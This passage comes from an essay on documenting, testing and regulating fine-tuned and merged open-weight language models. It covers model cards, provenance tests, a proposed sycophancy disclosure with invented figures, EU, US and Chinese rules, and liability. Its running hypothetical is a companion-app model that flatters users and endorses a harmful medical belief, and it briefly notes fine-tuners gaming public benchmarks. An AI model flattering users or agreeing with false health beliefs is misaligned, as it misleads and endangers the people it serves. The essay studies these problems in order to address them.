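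The companion-app company should therefore test the exact file it serves. It could measure the effect of the training and merging by comparing that file with the lab's model in the same compressed format. Comparing the file with the lab's full-precision release would also include the effect of compression, giving the total change that reaches users.

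## What do model cards tell users now, and what should they disclose?

The two fine-tuners would have saved the companion-app company some work if they had compared their models with the lab's and published the results. The model card is the obvious place for such results. But cards for derivatives are usually short, software writes parts of many, and the researchers who survey them haven't counted how many mention sycophancy.

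### Cards and parent tags

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019, while Mitchell was at Google, as a standard way to describe a model's intended uses, test conditions and limitations. Hugging Face adopted the format after Mitchell moved there, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Each card on the platform is a text file. Its header gives details such as the license in a form software can read, and the uploader can write anything in the body. The standard template has sections for bias, risks and limitations, but uploaders don't have to fill them in.

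The header can also record a parent model. A fine-tune gets a tag that starts with "base_model:finetune:" and ends with the parent's identifier, and adapters get a similar one. Users can follow these tags from model to model to trace the lineage, as far as uploaders have declared it. But the identifier contains only the publisher's and model's names, so if the publisher later replaces the files, the tag doesn't show which version the fine-tuner started from.

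### Documentation shrinks down the lineage

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used these tags to build family trees from 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. The tree for one of IBM's Granite models, for example, has 146 derivatives over five generations. Some models in the data were nearly 40 generations from the root of their tree.

About 67% of the models had a card. The median card had 2,073 characters, or roughly 240 words, and the shortest had 11 characters. The average was 3,576 characters, but a few very long cards raise it, including one of 18 million characters.

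Most of the models without a card had no declared relatives. Derivatives nearly always had a card, but it was about 5,000 characters shorter than the parent model's, or roughly half as long. About 30% of derivatives had cards with the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically", which probably come from the software people use for fine-tuning.

A shorter card can be just as useful. A fine-tuner doesn't need to copy the developer's installation instructions, and software may record the training settings more reliably than a person would. But software can't supply the hobbyist's reason for wanting a warmer model, and it won't report whether the result flatters people unless someone tests for that.

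The child model's license also differed from its parent's in about 48,000 (14.98%) of 320,065 parent-child pairs. Most changes went from restrictive terms to permissive ones. For instance, the Gemma license in the data bars sexual chatbots and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement. When the child of a Gemma model had a different license, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such conditions.

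Not all of these changes are violations. A fine-tuner may add restrictions to a permissively licensed model, or get the developer's permission to change the terms. But a companion-app company that reads only the last card in the chain could break a rule it has never seen.

Laufer and colleagues could include only the relationships that uploaders had declared. Changes to Hugging Face's upload forms also affect what people fill in, so some of the trends may reflect those changes more than changes in what users do.

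### Newer counts

By mid-2026 the platform had 2.94 million public models. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) took the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads and used a program to turn each model's available documentation into something like a list of ingredients.

| Information found | Share of models |
|---|---|
| License | 73% |
| Datasets | 39% |
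| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Link to a research paper | 14% |
| Safety risks | 10% |

Model cards described limitations for 49% of the models whose publishers had also linked a paper and listed a dataset, and for 7% of those whose publishers had done neither.

These shares are probably too low, because the program missed some information. It found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, which is hard to believe. *AI Transparency Atlas*, a 2025 review of 100 Hugging Face cards, found that about 60% covered uses the model was not meant for. A field can also be filled in but useless. Nearly all of the 97,940 models had a description, but only 211 descriptions went beyond placeholder text.

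The most popular models are better documented. Chae and colleagues looked at the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026 and found that 498 had a card and 75% mentioned something related to safety. The 75% figure is generous because the search terms included "capabilities", "availability" and "environment", so a card that only promoted a model's capabilities would count. The search terms also covered hallucination, bias, over-reliance and treating a model as human, but not sycophancy or flattery.

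Among these 500 models, download counts explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance terms a card contained. The developer mattered much more. Cards from Meta and Google had more safety terms and Qwen's had fewer, so people who build on Qwen, the most widely reused family, often start from a parent model with little safety documentation. Many safety sections gave only general warnings, such as that the model may generate harmful content, and described no tests.

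The best figures for ordinary derivatives come from Han and Takahashi. Of the 1,298 model cards that passed their keyword search, 1,067 described the task, 1,060 the training method, 362 the dataset, and 147 any safety aim or measure. Only 65 covered all four. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to assess the cards, so the counts are approximate.

They also recorded what the cards of the models they tested contained. Five of these show the range:

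| Model | Training data on the card | Safety information on the card |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, Meta's release | None recorded | Meta's default safety measures |
| Qwen3 1.7B, Alibaba's release | None recorded | None |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO, a Llama derivative | Nvidia's content-safety dataset | Content safety |
| Vikhr-Instruct, a Llama derivative | A named instruction dataset | None |
| hh_harmful, a Qwen derivative | A dataset of harmful examples | None |

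The safety information was a poor guide to behavior. Vikhr-Instruct had none and was the only Llama derivative whose safety score rose, while Aegis-SFT-DPO had some and its score fell more than any other third-party model's. Excluding Meta's own base model, the four Llama derivatives with a safety note lost 4.8 points on average, and the three without one lost 0.8. Seven models are too few to show that a safety note is a bad sign, and one of the four notes disclosed that the maker had removed refusals.

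None of these surveys counted cards that report sycophancy, candor or a measured comparison with the parent model. The number is unknown but probably small, since so few derivatives have any safety information.

### When nobody declares the parent

Nobody can compare a fine-tuned model with the original release without knowing which model the original was. Several research groups have developed tests for whether one model was derived from another. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes one that requires only sending prompts to both models, so it also works on a chatbot whose owner keeps the weights private.

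The tester sends both models the same short, random prompts and records the next token, meaning the next word or piece of a word. The prompts must have unpredictable continuations, because almost any model would complete "To be or not to" in the same way. If f is the suspected parent, g is the suspected derivative and there are T prompts, their similarity is

μ = (number of prompts on which f and g give the same token) / T

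No fixed value of μ proves descent, since unrelated models also agree some of the time. The tester therefore also measures how often g agrees with several control models unrelated to it, and concludes that g is a derivative of f only if g agrees with f significantly more often than with every control.

Suppose a tester sends 1,000 prompts, and the companion app's model matches the lab's model on 620 and the closest control on 410. The standard error of that 21-point gap is about 2 points, so chance is a very poor explanation. If the counts were 430 and 410, the tester would have learned almost nothing.

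Nikolić and colleagues tested the method on over 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters. It found 80–90% of the real parent-child pairs (recall), and 90–95% of the pairs it flagged were real (precision).

Precision would be much worse if a host ran the test on everything. A test might catch 85% of related pairs and wrongly flag 5% of unrelated ones. If half of the pairs are related, 94% of the pairs it flags will be related. If only 10 pairs in 1,000 are related, it will flag 8 or 9 related pairs and about 50 unrelated ones, so only about 15% of its flags will be correct. A positive result therefore justifies asking an uploader about a model's origin, but not removing the model automatically.

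The method can also fail if someone has heavily retrained or disguised the model. Newer tests are designed to be less fragile. *Stemma* (2026) reduces each answer to one of a limited set of decisions, because a test that depends on exact wording can break when a deployer changes the prompt. *TokenPrint* (2026) compares the most likely tokens for 250 fixed knowledge questions. Across 32 models, more closely related models had more similar results, but the paper does not claim that such similarity can prove exact descent.

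With open weights, a tester can compare the model files directly. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes a test that gives a p-value for the hypothesis that two models were trained independently. The test can't distinguish a parent and its child from two models with a common ancestor. That is a serious limitation for the companion app, because the lab's model, the hobbyist's version, the role-play model and the merge are all related. The test could connect the merge to the family without showing who made it from what.

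Arithmetic can do better for simple changes. The second person took a plain average, so anyone who suspects this can average the two parent files and check whether the numbers match. Subtracting the lab's weights from the hobbyist's leaves the LoRA adapter, which has a simple mathematical structure that full fine-tuning would almost never produce. Both checks require the parent files, so the averaging check fails if the hobbyist has deleted the warm version and nobody else kept a copy.

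### Seven fields for a trait disclosure

Chae and colleagues propose a detailed safety card designed to fit the documentation form that accompanies the EU AI Act. The card covers the parent model's version, merging, synthetic data, safety training and known failures. It also has a box to tick if the publisher compared the model's safety with its parent's, and another if the model corrects medical misinformation "when detected". It has no field for sycophancy or for the size of any change.

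Test scores are optional on their card because they consider a model's origins more important than benchmarks. But origins aren't enough to predict a model's traits. Some of the merges that Yang and colleagues made scored outside the range of all their parents, which even a perfect account of lineage would not have predicted. A publisher could also honestly tick the comparison box after running only a refusal test.

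Another possible home for better fields is a draft standard for documenting models and datasets, dated September 2025, which *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026) compares with existing Hugging Face cards. Wherever it goes, a useful trait disclosure could fit in seven fields:

- Exact versions: the original release, every direct parent and the file that the tester used. Each entry needs a hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if the file changes. Readers can then check that the results belong to the file they downloaded.
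- Training data: the kind, amount and source, whether a model wrote it, and whether it includes examples of correcting or refusing users. A summary is enough, since the publisher may have no right to share private conversations.
- Intended changes: what the fine-tuner was trying to do, so that readers can tell an aim from a side effect.
- Measured shifts: the score of each model on each trait, the difference and its margin of error.
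- Test settings: the questions, system prompt, sampling, reasoning mode, file format and judge.
- Tester: who ran the test, who paid for it, and whether others can repeat it.
- Known failures: real examples, along with anything important that nobody tested.

Here is how the second person might have filled it in for the companion-app merge. Every detail and number in the next two tables is invented.

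| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact versions | Original: the lab's 8-billion-parameter model, first release. Parents: the hobbyist's warm version, second upload, and the role-play model, first upload. Equal average. Hashes for all four files |
| Training data | None for the merge. Warm version: 3,000 affectionate conversations, mostly model-written, with no refusals and few corrections. Role-play model: its maker did not disclose the data |
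| Intended changes | Sound warmer and stay in character |
| Measured shifts | See the table below |
| Test settings | Single messages, no system prompt, temperature 0.7, 16-bit files. A language model judged the replies, and a person checked 100 of them |
| Tester | The second person, using a public test program |
| Known failures | In 6 of 10 tries, agreed that a user with normal readings could stop taking blood pressure tablets. The original did so in 2 of 10. Not tested: long conversations, compressed copies |

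| Test | Original | Merge | Shift in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses a user's false claim (600 questions) | 20% | 32% | +12 (8.4 to 15.6) |
| The same, when the user also feels low (600) | 24% | 41% | +17 (12.9 to 21.1) |
| Praises a weak piece of writing (300) | 18% | 21% | +3 (−1.7 to 7.7) |
| Admits not knowing an answer (300) | 62% | 55% | −7 (−11.6 to −2.4) |

The intervals come from comparing the two models question by question. On the first test, suppose that only the merge endorsed 102 of the claims and only the original endorsed 30. The difference is 72 out of 600, or 12 points. The models disagreed on 132 questions, a share of 0.22, so the standard error is

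√((0.22 − 0.12²) / 600) = 0.0185

or 1.85 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 3.6 points on either side.

The interval for praise runs from a small decrease to an increase of almost 8 points, so writing "no change" on the card would be wrong.

A company that read this card would know that the model did worst with sad users who held false beliefs, and would see a failure almost identical to the one that later harmed its own user. It might still launch the app, but it could no longer say it had no reason to check.

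### Who should run the tests

Only the fine-tuner knows the training data and the aim, and can test the model before anyone downloads it. But fine-tuners also want people to like their models. The results for Tülu 3 showed that the conclusion can depend on the test, so fine-tuners can often get the result they want by choosing which test to run.

A host can remove that choice by asking every model the same questions under the same settings. It can also save a lot of work by testing the original release once and reusing its replies for thousands of derivatives, as long as the test stays the same.

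The invented disclosure above requires 1,800 replies from each model. At 200 tokens per reply and 50 tokens per second, that takes about two hours per model, plus grading. In Erfan and colleagues' data, 82,591 text-generation models had more than 100 downloads. Testing all of them at that rate would take around 165,000 hours on one graphics card. Large models would take longer, but processing many prompts at once would make the work much faster. That is a lot of computing, but it is realistic for a large platform that introduces the tests gradually.

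A standard test can't cover every use. For example, the host doesn't know when a company plans to give the model a romantic persona and six months of a user's history. If the test questions are public, fine-tuners can train on them, perhaps by accident. Hosts also benefit from more uploads and may not want to embarrass popular uploaders.

Outside evaluators are more independent, can keep their test questions secret, and can test a model in the setting where people will use it. But they are expensive, and there will never be enough of them to examine every hobbyist's merge.

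It would probably be best for the fine-tuner to describe the data and aims, the host to run a standard comparison, and outside evaluators to recheck the most important models and a random sample of others. The host should name who produced each result so that readers don't mistake a fine-tuner's own score for an independent one.

### What individual creators would accept

The people who would have to fill in these fields are often hobbyists. Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026), in *Policy or Community?*, interviewed 19 people in the United States who build models and share them online, 17 of whom had other full-time jobs. All 19 made image models, so the study is only indirect evidence about people who fine-tune language models.

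Twelve of the 19 model makers supported firm platform rules against models that can cause serious harm. The other seven also wanted to prevent such harm, but doubted that they could vouch for their own models because they didn't know everything about the models they had built on and couldn't control what users did afterward. If a rule required hobbyists to certify a model as safe, they would have to make a promise they don't think they can keep. To disclose a model's traits, they would only have to report what they did and what a test found.

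Some participants already run informal checks. One tried a fixed set of prompts on other people's models before choosing one to build on, and another shared work with about 50 community members who looked for errors. Participants complained that platform guidelines were vague and wanted specific instructions that applied equally to everyone, so a ready-made test would suit them better than a request to "consider the risks".

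The researchers also showed participants a mock-up of a tool for disclosing a model's parents, data, training method and safety checks. Eight saw it as a way to protect themselves, for example by setting clear limits on use. Others liked the publicity it could bring. Kang and colleagues warn that creators who treat disclosure as branding may exaggerate, or leave out awkward facts about where their material came from.

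This is most likely in the training-data field. Participants often collected images without confirming that they had a license, so a detailed answer could get them into legal trouble. "Not disclosed" should therefore be an acceptable entry. It is less helpful than the truth but much better than a false answer, and a company can treat it as a reason to test more carefully.

Requiring too much disclosure could also drive people away. Six participants already restricted some sharing to trusted private groups, and one said that the community takes new rules very personally. If the form is long or introduced without warning, some people will move their models to places without model cards.

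Language-model creators may be harder to persuade that they need a test than image-model creators, who can see an extra finger immediately. A sycophantic reply usually looks fine, especially to someone who shares the user's false belief.

### Cost, gaming and stale results

Full testing would burden a hobbyist with one graphics card, and it would be pointless for a model that only a few people download. Requirements could therefore depend on popularity. Every uploader could state the parent model and the intended changes, which takes a minute, and the host could run the standard comparison once a model passes 100 downloads. In the mid-2026 data, that threshold would cover about 3% of public models.

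But a download threshold would miss the companion app, because the company needed to download the model only once. The requirements therefore need a second trigger based on use. Before a company puts a model into a product for companionship or health advice, for instance, someone should complete the full disclosure, however obscure the model is. Only the company can start that process, because the host can't see how the model is being used.

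A host can make its tests harder to game by rotating the questions and keeping some secret, and an outside evaluator can repeat a sample of the tests with new questions. A large gap between the public and secret results would suggest that someone had trained the model on the public questions. These measures won't stop a determined cheat, but most fine-tuners have little reason to work around them.

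False reassurance is a real risk, but I worry more that a company can now mistake a lack of reported results for a clean result.

The legal scholars Ben-Shahar and Schneider argued in 2011 that compulsory disclosures such as privacy notices often fail to help the people they are meant for. Chae and colleagues cite this argument and reply that model cards have a more technical audience. That is a fair answer for the company's engineers, who can understand a 12-point shift and its interval. But the user with high blood pressure will never open a model card and depends on the company to act on it.

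The form can make engineers less likely to be overconfident. It should show what nobody tested as prominently as the scores and never combine the traits into a single grade or badge. Otherwise, models tested only with cheerful users would soon carry a green tick for "low sycophancy".

Test results also stop applying if someone merges or compresses the model again, because they were measured on a different file. Chae and colleagues propose a safety card on which publishers of derivatives must replace or update the parent's results. Many people will forget, so the host should automate part of this. When a new upload's hash doesn't match the tested file's, its page could show the parent's scores under the label "measured on a parent, not on this model", or leave them out.

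The host could use the same parent tags to warn people about problems in the models they built on. If the hobbyist found a problem in the warm version and withdrew it, the host could put a notice on the merge's page and email the second person. To reach the companion-app company, the host would also need to let deployers sign up for these notices.

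## What duties do AI regulations place on those who modify a model?

The hobbyist who made the lab's model warmer and the person who merged it almost certainly have no duties under the European Union's AI Act. The companion-app company has some, but none requires it to test for sycophancy. US state laws and Chinese rules mostly apply to whoever offers a chatbot to the public, so they also rarely cover people who only publish weights.

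### Three roles in the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as a person or organization that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name, whether paid or free. A general-purpose model, such as a chat model, can do a wide range of tasks competently. A system is a working product that may contain such a model. A deployer is a person or organization that uses a system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional.

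The companion-app company deploys a model in the everyday sense, but under the Act it is the provider of a system because it built the app and offers it under its own name. A care home that bought the app for its residents would be the deployer. The user chatting at home is neither a provider nor a deployer.

According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a lab that develops a model and uploads it to someone else's repository remains the provider of that original model, and the hosting platform does not become its provider.

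Model providers have to keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, and give information to companies that build on the model. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act classes as having "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

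The duties for AI systems depend on how the system is used. Most fall on providers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The provider of an ordinary chatbot must design it to tell people that they are talking to an AI, and deployers must disclose certain uses, such as deepfakes (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The companion-app company therefore has to tell its user that the friend is an AI, but not that it agrees with false beliefs more often than the lab's model does.

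### When a modifier becomes a provider

The EU AI Act does not specify when someone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model takes over the provider's duties, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) also points out. In July 2025, the European Commission took the view that a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

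The Commission measures compute in floating-point operations, the individual sums that a computer does during training. For many large language models, a good estimate is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model processes in training. If the lab trained its 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, and the hobbyist made two passes over 10 million tokens of conversation, the figures are:

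| | Tokens processed | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Threshold (one third) | 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| Hobbyist's fine-tuning | 20 million | 9.6 × 10¹⁷ |

The hobbyist's fine-tuning uses about 1/250,000 of the computation needed to reach the threshold. A single data-center graphics card doing 150 trillion operations a second would finish the fine-tuning in under two hours, but would take about 51 years to reach the threshold. LoRA needs somewhat less computation than the formula implies, so the true gap is a little wider.

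The number of parameters appears on both sides of the comparison, so for full fine-tuning it cancels out. A fine-tuner exceeds the threshold by training on more than a third as many tokens as the developer did. The Commission chose a relative threshold partly so that people who modify small models would face the same test as people who modify large ones.

The second person's merge involved no training. For the most advanced models, the Commission counts the compute used to produce merged weights toward the combined model's total. But it uses that total to decide whether a model has systemic risk, and the lab's model is about 14 times too small for the presumption to apply. It would be odd to treat the second person as having used the lab's compute just because they averaged two files.

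Fixed thresholds apply only if the modifier cannot be expected to know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it. The threshold is then a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10²³ if it doesn't. People sometimes mistake these figures for the general rule. The second, about 3.3 × 10²², is roughly seven times lower than the correct threshold for the lab's model, so using it by mistake would make some modifiers think they were providers when they weren't. The hobbyist would still be below it by a factor of almost 35,000.

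The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the European Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", when they pass the one-third threshold. The FAQ treats the threshold as decisive, whereas the guidelines call it indicative and allow for case-by-case judgment. A fine-tuner below it will therefore very probably, but not certainly, avoid becoming a provider.

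### Whether a loss of candor is a significant change

To use that leeway against someone who had published a much more sycophantic model, a regulator would have to show a significant change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

A change in generality is the hardest to argue, since a sycophantic model can still write emails, summarize reports and explain tax forms. A change in capabilities is not much easier to argue, because the warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained mostly kept their scores in general knowledge and math. A model that stops correcting false medical beliefs has arguably lost a capability. But if it still answers correctly when asked neutrally, it has kept the knowledge, so I think a court would be more likely to see a change in behavior.

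The argument from systemic risk looks more promising, because the Act's definition includes foreseeable harm to public health that can spread at scale. A model that encouraged a million people to stop taking their tablets would surely qualify in the ordinary sense of the words. But the risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and 8-billion-parameter models flatter people too. The argument would work best for a frontier-scale model whose unusual persuasiveness made its flattery more dangerous, and would not work for the companion app.

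### For and against counting compute

Compute is a reasonable way to sort millions of models. A fine-tuner can estimate it from two numbers before publishing anything, without choosing a benchmark or trusting a judge, and the European Commission accepts an error of up to 30%. Sycophancy tests can give conflicting results for the same model, so a hobbyist whose legal status depended on them could not know in advance which rules applied.

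A compute threshold also suits some of the duties it triggers. Someone who trains on trillions of tokens has used a lot of new material, so it makes sense to ask where it came from and whether they respected copyright. The Commission admits that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability. It says that few modifications may exceed the threshold now, and describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking.

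A compute threshold can miss changes in a model's traits, because these can take very little training. Fine-tuning on a few thousand replies was enough to make models warmer and less accurate, and scaling a weight difference can strengthen a trait with no further training. Both use far less than a third of the original compute, but a company that trained on 5 trillion more tokens of ordinary web text would exceed that threshold even if the model's manner barely changed.

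Regulators can write rules about a system's behavior that apply regardless of how much compute a modifier used. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned providers from putting an AI system on the market if it lacks reasonable safeguards and foreseeably and reproducibly generates child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its recitals list refusal training and data cleaning as possible safeguards, and allow corrective measures to vary with how a system is released, including as open source.

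Sycophancy is harder to handle this way. People can agree that a system should never produce abuse images, but every chat model is sometimes sycophantic, so a rule would need a tolerable rate and an agreed test. I'd therefore keep the compute test for duties about training data, but it is a poor test of whether users face a different model.

### What a modifier has to do after crossing the line

Suppose a company trains the lab's model on another 6 trillion tokens of legal and medical text. That is more than a third of the 15 trillion tokens the lab used, so the company becomes the provider of the new model. Its documentation has to cover only the modification, and its copyright policy and training summary have to cover only the 6 trillion tokens it added. If the company is based outside the EU, it may also have to appoint a representative there.

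The modifier has much heavier duties if the original model has systemic risk, because the European Commission then presumes that the modified model has it too. The modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks and take on the full duties of risk assessment, incident reporting and security. The Commission's reason is that the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen what such a large modification would do.

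Publishers of open-source models without systemic risk don't have to keep the technical documentation, supply information to companies that build on their models, or appoint an EU representative. They still need the copyright policy and a summary of the training data, because publishing weights reveals little about that data.

To qualify, a publisher has to let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model. Research-only licenses don't qualify, nor do licenses that require a separate agreement once a product has a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licenses have included such a user limit. The publisher also can't charge for the model, offer it only on a site that makes money from advertising, or collect users' personal data in exchange, except for security.

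One condition of the exemption is that the publisher must make information about the model's use public, including its capabilities and limitations. This is a small step toward disclosing the model's traits, but the exemption also removes the duty to document evaluation results, which a companion-app company would need most.

A hobbyist may also be outside these rules because the Act covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, including free ones. Uploading an adapter for fun probably isn't commercial, though this is less clear if the uploader also takes paid commissions.

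### Changing a high-risk system

A separate rule for high-risk systems does not depend on compute. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, the official text as amended in July 2026, someone can become the provider of another company's high-risk system by putting their own name on it or modifying it substantially. They can also become the provider by changing the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

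A substantial modification is a change that the original provider did not plan for in its conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before sale. The change must also affect the system's compliance or intended purpose. A model's behavior can therefore matter here, unlike under the compute test. For example, if a fine-tune made a student assessment system grade flattering essays more leniently, its accuracy might no longer meet the requirements.

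Schnurr (2026) discusses several harder cases in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*. In one, a company uses a general-purpose chat system to build a tool that ranks job applicants. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it changed the system's purpose, even though it didn't change any weights. In another, personnel staff use a general assistant to compare résumés but still rank the candidates by hand, and it's unclear whether that counts as a change of purpose.

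Schnurr also describes a hospital where one system's risk scores feed into others. When the vendor recalibrates the first system, within its planned changes, the next one performs worse although nobody has touched it. Merging models raises a similar difficulty, since each contributor's change can look harmless alone. General-purpose systems have usually not had a conformity assessment either, so there is no approved version against which to judge the change.

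When someone takes over as provider of a high-risk system, the previous provider must hand over documentation, give access for testing and disclose known limitations and failure modes. The previous provider can avoid this by clearly stating in advance that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. Companies that supply a model for a high-risk system must also agree in writing on what information and help they will give. The exception for free, open-source components does not extend to general-purpose models, so in principle the lab could need an agreement with a company that simply downloaded its weights. It is unclear how that would work when the lab doesn't know who its users are.

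The companion app is probably not high-risk. Companionship is not among the Act's listed high-risk uses, and the company did not offer the app as a medical product. If it marketed the app as a way to manage medication, the app could fall under medical-device law and become high-risk, even with the same weights.

### What applies in December 2026

The duties for model providers have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could only start enforcing them a year later. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The limit for model providers is the higher of the two. Models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

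According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. The office has also opened a channel through which companies that build on a model can report its provider. The companion-app company could use the channel to complain about the lab, but not to get answers from the hobbyist, who has no provider duties to breach.

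Chatbot providers have had to tell users they are dealing with an AI since August 2, 2026. Providers of systems already on the market by then had until December 2 to start marking generated content in a form that software can detect. National authorities would normally supervise the companion app, because the AI Office handles systems mainly when the same corporate group made both the system and the model. Those authorities have been slow to prepare. 高 notes that only eight member states had reported setting up their contact point by March.

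The high-risk rules are not yet in force. The European Union postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Those dates also apply to the rules on substantial modification and on handing over information about failure modes. According to Schnurr, the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification as of June.

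The threshold for systemic risk could change sooner. The European Commission's *Article 51* sets it at 10²⁵ operations. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass it within months. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. If the Commission raised it, people who heavily modify large open-weight models could avoid the heaviest duties. The fallback figure for such models, which is a third of the threshold, would also rise.

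### US state laws

Some US state laws cover the largest AI developers, some cover automated decisions about people, and others cover companion chatbots. No state has a general equivalent of the EU's rules for model providers.

| Law | Who has the main duties | Position of a modifier |
|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI act (SB 53, 2025) | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations | Covered only if their own training is on that scale |
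| Colorado's 2026 act | Developers and deployers of technology used in important decisions about people | Outside the act unless the altered system is for such decisions |
| Connecticut's 2026 act, companion provisions | Operators | Covered if they also run the chatbot |
| California's companion-chatbot act (SB 243, 2025) | Operators | Covered if they also run the chatbot |
| New York's AI companion law (2025) | Operators | Covered if they also run the chatbot |

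Colorado's 2024 AI act went further toward covering modifiers. It counted anyone who "intentionally and substantially" modified an AI system as a developer, and developers of high-risk systems would have had to document them and guard against discrimination. The state replaced the act in 2026, before its main duties took effect. The new act concentrates on matters such as hiring, lending and housing, so it does not cover a chatbot modified to be warmer, however much its maker changed the weights.

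The companion laws fit the app much better. California's act defines an operator as someone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state. That describes the company, but not the lab or the two people who only uploaded files. The operator must make clear that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and must have a protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts and self-harm. New York requires a similar protocol and regular reminders that the companion is not human.

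These duties apply no matter who made the model warm, even if the company did it with a system prompt, so the operator can't avoid them by blaming a stranger's merge. But the duties cover disclosure and self-harm, and the user with high blood pressure knew that the friend was artificial and never mentioned suicide, so the company could comply fully with both laws and still serve the same model.

### China's rules

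China also places most duties on the service provider. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply to organizations and individuals who offer a service to the public in mainland China, including through an API. They exempt research and development that isn't released for public use. Providers whose services could influence public opinion need a security assessment and must file details of their algorithms with the authorities.

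Unlike the EU guidelines, the measures set no compute threshold for duties on fine-tuning. A provider must use lawfully sourced data and foundation models for both initial training and later optimization, and it is responsible for the content its service generates. If the companion-app company operated in China, it would therefore have to answer for the model it had downloaded, including the hobbyist's changes. The hobbyist would probably have no such duties for only uploading the weights, but might if they ran a public demonstration of the model.

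China's internet regulator has come closer to regulating warmth and sycophancy directly. In December 2025 it published draft measures on services that imitate human personality and interact with people emotionally. The draft bars providers from manipulating users emotionally or misleading them into unreasonable decisions. It also calls for providers to watch for signs of emotional dependence and to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

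An AI companion that tenderly tells someone to stop taking their tablets comes close to what the draft describes. Whether a regulator would call this a violation might depend on intent, and nobody set out to mislead the user. The company would still be the one answering the regulator's questions, and without a comparison between its model and the lab's, it would have little evidence to offer.

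## Who can be held liable when a modified model causes harm?

Suppose the companion-app user has a stroke a few weeks after giving up the blood pressure tablets and wants compensation. The company is the easiest party to sue and has the fewest defenses. The lab, the hobbyist or the person who made the merge could also have to pay, depending largely on whether they supplied their model commercially and whether it already had the fault when they published it.

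There is little law on this question. The American cases below concern chatbots that companies run on their own servers, and the EU's new product liability rules apply only from December 9, 2026, so courts have not interpreted them yet.

### What a claimant has to prove

An injured user in the United States can seek to hold someone liable in four main ways. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's death, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida considered all four under Florida law. Other states' tests differ in detail.

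| Route | What the claimant must show | Applied to the companion app |
|---|---|---|
| Strict product liability | A defect in a product caused the harm, however careful the maker was | The app's tendency to endorse false beliefs made it unsafe and led to the stroke |
| Negligence | The defendant owed a duty of care, broke it and so caused the harm | The company could foresee the danger and did not take reasonable steps, such as testing |
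| Failure to warn | The lack of a warning caused the harm | The user would have kept taking the tablets if the company had warned that the app often agrees with mistakes |
| Consumer protection | Deceptive or unfair conduct caused a loss | The company misled the user, for example by advertising honest advice |

Since one bad reply doesn't establish a trait, the claimant needs the kind of repeated testing that nobody did before the app's launch.

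Florida negligence law imposes a duty on people who create a foreseeable risk and are in a position to control it. The company can change its model at any time, but the lab controlled only what it released and how it tested the model. A claim against the lab would therefore have to focus on what it did before publication.

A failure-to-warn claim fails if the user ignored a warning or already knew about the risk. The user knew the friend was artificial, but that isn't the same as knowing that it tends to agree with false beliefs.

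Consumer protection claims depend more on what a company tells people. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a suit that California filed against OpenAI on November 16, alleging inadequate safeguards and misleading public statements about safety. A company that promised "honest support" without testing for it could face a similar complaint, though the California suit isn't about sycophancy.

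### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had spent months talking to characters on Character.AI, the company's companion app. The founders had earlier built language models at Google.

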